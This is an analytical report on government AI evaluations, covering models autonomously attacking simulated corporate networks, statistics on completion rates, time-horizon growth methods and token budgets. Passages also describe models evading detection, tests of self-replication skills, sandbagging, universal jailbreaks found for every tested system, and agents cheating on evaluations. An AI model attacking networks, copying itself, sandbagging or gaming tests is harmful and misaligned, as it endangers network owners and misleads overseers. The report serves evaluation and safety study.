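The average number of steps can be misleading without the number of completed runs. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs and finished three of them. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 total steps, so the other seven averaged only about 18. That is not much more than the average of 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished a run. Mythos Preview's advantage therefore came largely from the three runs it finished.

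The steps also vary in how long they take. One might take a competent person ten minutes and the next several hours, so completing 16 of 32 steps does not mean a model has half the ability needed. Each step also depends on the ones before it, so a model that gets stuck early is never tested on the later ones. This happened on the institute's other early range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the part made up of ordinary IT systems, so the institute could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment.

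A stall is also hard to interpret because the model may lack the security skill for a particular step or may have lost track of its plan after hours of work. UK AISI points out that the step counts alone do not show which is the cause.

"The Last Ones" is much easier to attack than a well-defended network of the same size. No one monitors it, and it lacks defensive software that many companies use. Setting off alerts carries no penalty, so a model that would trigger alarms in a real company gets the same score as one that avoids detection. The institute also planted the weaknesses that make up the route, so the attack is always possible, while an attacker on a real network may spend days looking for a route that does not exist.

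### Results from March to May 2026

UK AISI published its first comparison on the ranges in March 2026, testing seven language models on two ranges. In April the institute described Mythos Preview as the first model to finish "The Last Ones", so none of those seven can have finished it. GPT-5.5 became the second at the end of April. In May the institute reported new results, including some from a checkpoint taken later in Mythos Preview's training.

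The table shows these results and the December results on Zero Energy, a harder range. The 95% Wilson intervals were calculated for this report from the published counts.

| Published | Model | Range | Runs completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None | — |
| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 6–51% |
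| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cooling Tower | None | — |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None | — |
| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
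| 1 December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

It is tempting to read the April results as a ranking, with Mythos Preview at three completions and GPT-5.5 at two. Ten runs are far too few for that. If a model completes $k$ of $n$ runs, with $\hat p = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval for its true completion rate is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

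For GPT-5.5, $\hat p = 0.2$ and $n = 10$, so

$$\frac{0.2 + 0.192 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.016 + 0.0096}}{1.384} = \frac{0.392 \pm 0.314}{1.384},$$

which runs from about 6% to 51%. The same calculation for three completions gives about 11% to 60%. The two intervals overlap almost entirely. Even if both models had exactly a one-in-four chance of finishing a run, they would get different counts in about four out of five such comparisons.

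In the May results, GPT-5.5's count rose from two to three, matching Mythos Preview's April result. UK AISI does not explain the change. It may have tested a different version, since The Decoder says the accompanying chart shows a model called "GPT-5.5-Cyber".

Mythos Preview's rise from three completions to six is more impressive, but it is not conclusive on its own either. Under Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small counts, two equally good checkpoints would differ by three or more about 37% of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", which no model had done before, and that is better evidence that it had improved.

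Comparisons with older models are weaker still. UK AISI made ten full-length runs each with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but only five each with several older models, including Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. It stopped all runs of GPT-4o and Sonnet 3.7 at a tenth of the full text allowance.

### Zero Energy

In April, UK AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the best models, and said it would build harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, described in UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). The range simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the American security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity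 authority, helped review its security architecture.

This range differs from "The Last Ones" mainly in that no one deliberately built an attack route into it. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a path through a company network after experts have checked the network's design for weaknesses. The institute therefore could not be sure that the range was solvable until the first success.

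*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network from the technical report. The network has three separately administered parts, for corporate systems, management and research. Its protections include a dedicated computer for the most sensitive administrative work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that looks for signs of attack. The model started on a machine connected to the network, without login credentials. Its only guidance was the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part.

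GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed; an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that UK AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text or different prompts.

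The runs are enough to rank Sol below GPT-6.2 Astra, at least on this network. If Sol had made only three attempts and were as good as GPT-6.2 Astra, the chance that it would account for all three failures in the two models' 15 runs would be one in 455. The two Astra models can't be ranked by completion rate because neither ever failed, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. For comparison, a full-length run of "The Last Ones" with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

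News coverage often led with a smaller figure. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long. Some reports also compared those five hours with the five months the institute had spent building the range. Thesis9 notes that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. A useful comparison would be with the time a team of human attackers needs on the same network.

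UK AISI also found it striking that the models treated obstacles as research problems, testing their own guesses about how the secured systems worked and writing or fixing tools as needed. Models had not done this on its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because they could finish those ranges without doing so, by finding weaknesses that experts had put there.

Irregular, the company that helped build the narrow tasks, tested two of the same models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on small network attack challenges, and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Small failure rates add up over a long attack. A model that gets each step right 94% of the time and cannot retry would complete a chain of 32 steps only about 14% of the time. Real agents can retry, so the calculation exaggerates the effect, but it helps explain how two models with similar scores on short tasks can score at opposite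 extremes on a range.

### The safeguards and the setup error

UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. The results therefore apply to anyone who steals the model or finds a way around its protections. The institute stresses that they do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

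A misconfigured router in the range also made the task easier. The models were supposed to break into the company's outward-facing machines before they could reach anything inside. Instead, they could reach protected internal services and the domain controllers, the servers that manage logins for the network, from their starting machine. UK AISI describes this position as assumed compromise, as if an attacker already had a foothold.

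The models did not have to break in from outside, so the 23 successes are no evidence that they could break into such a company that way. The comparison between models is much less affected, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time. The contrast with "The Last Ones" also holds, because that attack starts from inside the network too.

The error's implications for an attacker who already has a foothold are harder to judge. An ordinary foothold might be one employee's laptop, which can connect only to the systems that the employee needs. The models may have had a better starting point, since they could reach the domain controllers immediately. But they had no passwords and still had to get through services that the builders had deliberately secured. The result probably holds for an attacker with a well-placed foothold. With a poor one, the completion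 rate might well fall below 100%, and the cost would probably rise. To measure this, UK AISI plans to test starting points outside and inside the network separately in the next version of the range.

The error also shows that a network can be less secure than its design. Specialists had reviewed the plans for Zero Energy, but the router still let through connections it should have blocked. Companies make similar mistakes, so the error may have made the range more realistic than intended, but it also made the range less secure.

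Zorz lists other ways in which the network was not fully secured. The institute had turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored login secrets, because they did not work well inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September onward, although the test of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. Both made the network easier to attack, but it is hard to say by how much without running the range again.

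### Completed ranges and defended networks

UK AISI concluded from Mythos Preview's success in April that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone had given it access to the network. The institute said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

The Zero Energy results support the stronger conclusion that two models can reliably find their own way through a network that specialists had tried to secure. Reliability matters because an attacker who expects to fail seven times out of ten has to risk discovery repeatedly. But all 23 successes were on the same network, so they are good evidence of how often the models would get through Zero Energy again, but much weaker evidence of how often they would get through a different company's network. To measure that, the institute would need many hardened ranges, each of which takes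 five months to build.

The larger gap in the test is that Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Such a team might disconnect a suspicious machine or reset a stolen password partway through the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would give defenders a lot of time to act if they noticed anything. The test did not measure whether defenders would notice, or whether the models could keep their access or cause damage afterwards.

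Tests by Irregular provide some evidence on the first of these points. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 52% of Irregular's evasion challenges, which test the ability to avoid detection, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at 51%. GPT-6 Astra therefore seems much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding a way through a network, but hardly better at staying hidden there. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

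That finding complicates one use of the Zero Energy result. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its own safety framework, and UK AISI says its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only the general goal. UK AISI's evidence is relevant to the second criterion, but whether it is sufficient depends on what counts as hardened. Zero Energy was hardened by the standard of an expert design review, but not in the sense of having every protection switched on and a team monitoring it. Treating the models as Critical is still the sensible choice for OpenAI, because underrating them would do much more harm than excessive caution.

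Some features of the test may also have made the models look weaker than they are. The models had no internet access, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways to break in. UK AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", and notes that better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve it. The institute did not test how much the models would help a skilled human attacker, who might supply the stealth they lack.

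RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that cyber evaluations should go beyond capture-the-flag tasks and passive systems, and include people or software that respond to an attack. In April, UK AISI said that future ranges would have active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy only partly fulfils that plan, because it has protective software on its machines but no one to respond to an incident.

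The NCSC responded to the result without waiting for such a test. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) says that the progress of frontier models is changing the calculation of risk for every organisation. A week earlier, the agency had reported on actual attacks against British organisations. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes its finding that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The attackers were using widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. So far, their targets have resembled the weakly defended network of "The Last Ones" more than Zero Energy.

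## The trend reports and their growth rates

The Zero Energy tests covered three models on one network. UK AISI also pools its results across many models and several years to show how fast models in general are improving. It first did this publicly in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of 18 December 2025, which draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. Until then, it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

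The Trends Report covers models released from 2022 to October 2025. Its charts plot scores against release dates, but UK AISI chose not to label the models or their developers. Without labels, readers can't compare a score with the developer's system card, or tell whether an improvement came from one company or several. The report does name two recent safeguards as examples, OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, which UK AISI published later, names ten models that the institute ran on its capture-the-flag tasks. All ten are from Anthropic or OpenAI, and only three came out in the period the Trends Report covers.

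The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says the findings will inform policy and the government's work with developers. The government also said the Trends Report would become a regular publication. However, UK AISI's list of posts showed no second edition as of 25 November 2026, almost a year later. The nearest thing to an update is the institute's May 2026 post on the growth of cyber capabilities.

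### Findings by domain

The best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to about 50% in 2025. A model first completed expert-level tasks in 2025. The UK government's press release says these tasks require up to ten years of experience, but ten years is the minimum. Models still did poorly on a cyber range, where they increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but rarely found the other two. That finding was out of date within four months, when Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones".

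In biology and chemistry, the institute used two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. The experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best models scored up to 60% higher than the biology experts in relative terms, or about 61% on the test. Most of the experts had doctorates, but the institute also accepted equivalent professionals, such as people with at least four years in biosecurity policy. If many of the experts lacked laboratory experience, their scores would be easier to beat.

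UK AISI also tested whether models help non-experts write instructions for recovering a virus in the laboratory. Some participants used a frontier model and others had only the internet. Those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Because these are odds rather than probabilities, a 20% success rate in the internet group would imply about 54% in the model group. This is more direct evidence of uplift than the question sets, though writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out. Models were weaker at designing plasmids, the circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. They could find the right sequences online but often failed to join them in the correct order.

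The PDF version of the Trends Report says that models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to 42% in mid-2025. The institute also tested skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet, such as passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and stay there. The tests are simplified, and the institute thought models were unlikely to succeed at copying themselves in the real world.

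It also looked for *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming in a test. Models could sandbag when told to, but an automated search of more than 2,700 transcripts found no model reasoning about sandbagging without being told to. The search would have missed a model that sandbagged without writing down its intention.

The institute found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. The most widely quoted safeguard result compares two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system's protections against biological misuse and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break the second's. The Trends Report doesn't say that the two systems came from the same developer, though the government's press release presents the result as progress "between model generations". The report also found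 that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic jailbreaks. General capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness across models, so more capable models do not automatically have better safeguards.

The chapter on social effects relies mainly on surveys and experiments with people. In a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Another survey, of nearly 2,500 voters, found that 32% of chatbot users had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot became about as well informed as those who searched the internet. A separate study found that larger models were more persuasive and techniques that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate.

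The Trends Report also estimated from outside data that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

### How a time horizon works

Success rates are awkward for measuring growth because they can't exceed 100%. For its best-known trend, UK AISI therefore used a method from METR, the nonprofit that supplied some of the software tasks in the joint reports. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task that it completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, regardless of how long the model takes.

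The evaluator first needs a human time for each task. METR usually has about four software engineers attempt a task, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts the same tasks several times, and an automatic scorer records each success or failure. Next, the evaluator fits a curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the human time $t$. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give METR's original formula for each model as

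$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t.$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how capable the model is, and $\beta$ how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving for the time at which the model succeeds with probability $q$ gives the horizon

$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and $\beta = 0.69$, so its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are even at 60 minutes, two to one at 30 and four to one at 15. Four to one is a probability of 80%, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. On a four-hour task, the model would succeed 20% of the time.

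The 50% horizon can realistically be four times as long as the 80% horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, notes that METR's 80% horizon reaches a given 50% horizon about 14 months later, after two doublings. The two horizons grow at almost the same rate, doubling every 212 and 213 days. The choice of threshold therefore greatly changes the task length reported but hardly affects the growth rate.

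Finally, the evaluator plots the horizons of successive leading models on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon on software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the earlier steps do not use release dates, so the method does not build in the exponential growth.

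A time horizon applies only to tasks like those in the suite used to measure it. The Trends Report cites METR's finding that horizons are lengthening in many domains, including visual computer use, but their lengths differ greatly between domains. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, partly because the models process images poorly.

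### From eight months to 4.7

In the Trends Report, the 50% horizon on cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimated a doubling time of roughly eight months and called this "an estimated upper bound", which means progress may have been faster. It left this qualification out of the executive summary and the press release. It also wrote in the summary that "performance in some areas" is doubling, although the doubling was in the length of the tasks.

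In February 2026 the institute made a new estimate, which it published in its May post on cyber capability. The 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering). If the doubling time is $D$ months, the horizon grows in a year by a factor of $2^{12/D}$. The two estimates give

$$2^{12/8} \approx 2.8 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{12/4.7} \approx 5.9.$$

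If the horizon starts at one hour, it reaches eight hours after two years at the slower rate and about 34 hours, most of a working week, at the faster rate.

By the time the post appeared, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had performed well above both trend lines. The institute said it could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, which was reasonable given only two models.

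To check whether the estimate depended on any one model, the institute refitted the line with each model left out in turn. Without the two newest models, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This range is reassuring, but it is not a confidence interval, because every fit used the same tasks and human times. Even this narrow range implies 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold growth in a year.

### The starting date

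The estimated doubling time fell from eight months in November to 4.7 months in February, but the two estimates cover different periods. The November estimate goes back to early 2023, while the February one starts in late 2024 and so leaves out the slower years. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up between November and February. The change of threshold from 50% to 80% can't explain the difference, since the institute's November estimate was eight months for both.

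The estimated doubling time can depend heavily on which years the trend covers. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a separate study of 291 cyber tasks, in which Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models since 2019 but 5.7 months for those since 2024. The yearly growth factors in the table are calculated from the published doubling times.

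| Estimate | Tasks | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | Software | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
| UK AISI, December 2025 | Cyber | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | About 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| UK AISI, from METR's results | Software | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
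| Lyptus Research | Cyber | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

The estimates that start in 2024 all show faster progress than those that start earlier. This suggests that progress sped up around 2024, and that a single trend line through all the years understates the recent pace. But the acceleration was probably already under way when the institute published its eight-month figure, so the new estimate is partly a better description of the same period.

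METR's software tasks provide only partly independent evidence for the trend. They differ from the tasks in the British cyber suite, so a quirk of that suite is unlikely to have produced the trend. But the two sets of results come from largely the same models, and there are few of them. The late starting date also leaves little to fit, since the period from late 2024 to February 2026 contains only three or four doublings at a doubling time of 4.7 months.

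The earlier trend may also have looked too slow because the institute tested later versions of some models released before 2025 but plotted them at the original release dates. If the later versions were better, the early part of the line was too high, making the overall slope too shallow.

### Estimated human times

The horizons in the Trends Report are based on experts' estimates of how long each cyber task would take, and most of the tasks still had no human timing in May 2026. METR relied less on estimates, using them for only 29% of its 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

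If the experts' time estimates were wrong by the same factor on every task, every horizon would shift by that factor and the growth rate would stay the same. The growth rate would be affected if they misjudged long tasks by a larger factor than short ones. Suppose they were right about ten-minute tasks but guessed 16 hours for tasks that really take eight, with the error growing steadily in between. Estimated time would then be proportional to true time raised to the power of about 1.18, and the true doubling time would be 4.7 × 1.18, or about 5.5 months. An error this large would change the estimate noticeably, but growth would still be rapid.

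Even with accurate human times, a task that takes people longer is not always harder for a model. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty barely rose as human time increased from two to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

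Nobody has shown that the British cyber tasks have the same flat stretch. If they do, some of the early growth in the cyber horizon was easier to achieve than it appears on the chart. UK AISI puts the 80% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at only 16 minutes, so the flat stretch could affect fairly recent models too.

### Too few long tasks

The method works only if the model fails some of the tasks. If a model solves nearly all of them, the fitted curve stays close to 100% across the suite, and the results do not show where it would drop to 80%. The British suite reached this point in spring 2026, when Mythos Preview no longer failed even the suite's six longest tasks.

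UK AISI could calculate horizons for the newest models only because it capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Without the cap, success rates were too high. The cap keeps old and new models comparable, but it also means the trend partly measures how much models can do on a small token budget. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, for models of the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens.

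METR had the same problem with its software tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range spans almost four doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the British rate. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the last model METR added to its chart was Claude Mythos, in May 2026.

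The shortage of long tasks began earlier. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Since the topics of these tasks are public, a developer could train on similar ones, even by accident, and raise its model's time horizon. A commenter replied that this casts doubt on the latest scores, but much less on a six-year trend that also appears in other data. The reply is convincing for the long trend, but less so for a trend that starts in late 2024, because a few recent models determine its slope.

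Some of this noise affects all models alike. If the six longest British tasks happen to be unusually easy for AI, they raise the horizon of every model that can reach them. METR notes that this makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise than the individual horizons. But only the newest models can reach the longest tasks, so an unrepresentative sample of those tasks could still change the slope at the end of the trend line.

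To measure the growth rate of models as capable as the two Astra models, the institute would need dozens of tasks that take people days or weeks, and it would have to pay experts to attempt them. Adding cyber ranges to the suite would not be enough. The institute left its ranges out of the horizon estimates in May because it had only two, and a range counts as one task however many steps it has. Even Zero Energy would not help with the Astra models, because neither ever failed it.

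## How token budgets, agent setup and cheating change a score

UK AISI calculated its cyber growth rates from tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. Evaluators choose a token cap before a test begins, along with the prompts, the tools, whether the model can reach the internet, and how to score a solution that breaks the rules. Some of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two leading models.

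### Token budgets

Evaluators cap tokens, steps, time or money to keep tests affordable and comparable. Until late 2025 the caps seemed to have little effect on scores, because most models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes long before they reached the limit.

UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, showed that this was no longer true of the newest models. UK AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Such long attempts produce more text than a model can take in at once, so UK AISI used *compaction*, which condenses the record of earlier work.

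Both older and newer models did better with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more. About 8% of UK AISI's tasks yielded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate $S$ rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget $B$ doubled:

$$S(B) \approx a + b\log_2 B.$$

Going from 10 million to 50 million tokens is about 2.3 doublings. If the 8% of tasks added about eight points to the success rate, $b$ would be about 3.4 points per doubling, and another eight points would require a budget of 250 million tokens.

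The average attempt at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. At that average, running 95 tasks five times each would cost about $4,750 per model, which a government institute can easily afford. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is too small for most attempts to succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that can no longer succeed.

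The study's main weaknesses are that UK AISI and Irregular could not precisely separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them, and that they made too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

UK AISI extended the work to other subjects in *More compute, more capability*, published around the start of July 2026. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved results by about 25% on two software benchmarks. But evaluators often already allow more than one million tokens for such tasks. The technical paper, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measures the gain beyond the largest budget evaluators typically use. The researchers ran six models on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task.

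| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Budget tested | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
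| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Evaluators who already use the largest typical budgets for software therefore miss little, at least with this kind of agent. The 11.7-point gain in mathematics amounts to only about 1.4 problems, because the researchers used just 12 FrontierMath problems. In medicine, the models' scores levelled off within the usual budget. UK AISI thinks extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code or testing an exploit. Cyber tasks allow this, and all ten models in the paper's capture-the-flag data were still improving at 50 million tokens.

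### Budgets and the rate of progress

A token cap lowers scores most on long tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, UK AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The tokens needed grew roughly as human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times the tokens. If the budget is too small, a model therefore fails the longest tasks first, even if it has the skill to solve them. No model finished "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

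At the frontier, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the estimated 80% time horizon from roughly two hours to 14. Newer models gained most from the extra tokens, which is why the recent trend is about 60% steeper at the higher cap. Multiplying the slope by 1.6 divides the doubling time by 1.6, so a doubling time of 4.7 months, for example, would become 2.9 months, and yearly growth would rise from 5.9-fold to 17-fold. These figures are only illustrative, because UK AISI's 4.7-month estimate covers a longer period than the steeper trend.

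The higher cap also captures models' growing ability to use a large budget, so neither trend is the single correct measure of progress. The higher cap is more informative for judging the danger from attackers, because an attacker who expects to profit is unlikely to stop at a few dollars. But a low cap does not always distort comparisons between models. When UK AISI matched open-weight models with closed models of similar ability, it got the same matches at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

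### CAISI's weighted tokens

CAISI also caps tokens, but it counts them differently. At each step an agent normally rereads the whole record of its work, so most of the tokens in a long run are text the model has seen before. Rereading is cheap, because the computer can store and reuse much of the earlier processing. CAISI therefore counts output tokens in full, unique input tokens at 23% and total input tokens at 2%. If $O$ is the output, $U$ the unique input and $I$ the total input, the number of *weighted tokens* is

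$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I.$$

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 1,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back from its tools, and it rereads everything before the next step. Its output is 50,000 tokens. Its unique input is also 50,000 tokens, if only the tools' replies count. Its total input, including rereading, is 2.45 million tokens. The run uses 2.5 million tokens in the ordinary count, equal to UK AISI's lower cap, but only about 110,000 weighted tokens.

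CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens per task on its CTF-Archive cyber benchmark, so an agent like this one would have used only about a ninth of its budget. For this agent, the American test's "1M" would be much more generous than the "2.5M" in a British report, though a reader comparing the two figures could easily conclude that the American test was stricter.

The weights roughly follow prices. At the prices NIST lists for GPT-5.4 mini, new input costs about 17% as much as output, and stored input about 1.7%. A cap on weighted tokens is therefore close to a cap on spending at fixed prices.

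### The agent around the model

Both institutes have run tests with a *ReAct* agent, named for "reasoning" and "acting". The model reasons about its next step, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating this loop until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. The agents in the 2024 tests ran in the same kind of loop.

The software usually comes from Inspect, a testing framework that UK AISI made freely available in April 2024. It handles prompts, tools, multi-step exchanges and grading by other models. CAISI uses Inspect's built-in ReAct agent for most of its agent tests. Sharing a framework makes it easier for one institute to repeat the other's work, but each evaluator still has to choose the prompts, tools and limits.

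The rules for submitting answers also affect a score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* describes tests that let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt and counted the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 9.3 points when the model did not learn whether its answers were right, and 25.2 points when it did. Chatbot users rarely have an answer key, so the 25.2-point gain is a poor guide to ordinary use. The same feedback is more realistic in a cyber test, because an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in worked.

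A prompt can change a score more than the choice of model does. For its GLM-5.2 report, CAISI ran three mathematics benchmarks with a prompt recommended by Z.ai. Scores were 5–10% lower without the prompt, while the five models in the report were within four points of one another on each benchmark. The prompt only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. It contains no mathematical advice, so it probably helped by making the answers easier to grade.

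CAISI reports that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It attributes this to likely differences in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the agent software and the token budget, but does not estimate how much each contributes. The scores are useful for comparing models that CAISI tested in the same way. Comparing CAISI's score for a Chinese model with an American developer's score for its own model would be misleading, because the difference in setup would make the Chinese model look worse.

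A comparison can be unfair even when every model is run with the same settings. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup for them. A model's score can also change between reports. CAISI's July report scores GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on NIST's website put GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the change.

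### What counts as cheating

Faults in a test environment can raise a score even when a model breaks no rules, as the misconfigured router may have done on Zero Energy. In other cases, the model finds a shortcut the evaluators did not intend.

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 post on CAISI's research blog, Hamin and Edelman define cheating by its effect on the measurement. A model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, even if it breaks no stated rule and whatever its intentions. UK AISI defines cheating by the model's behaviour, as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. The US figures below count successful cheating and the UK figures count attempts, so they are not comparable.

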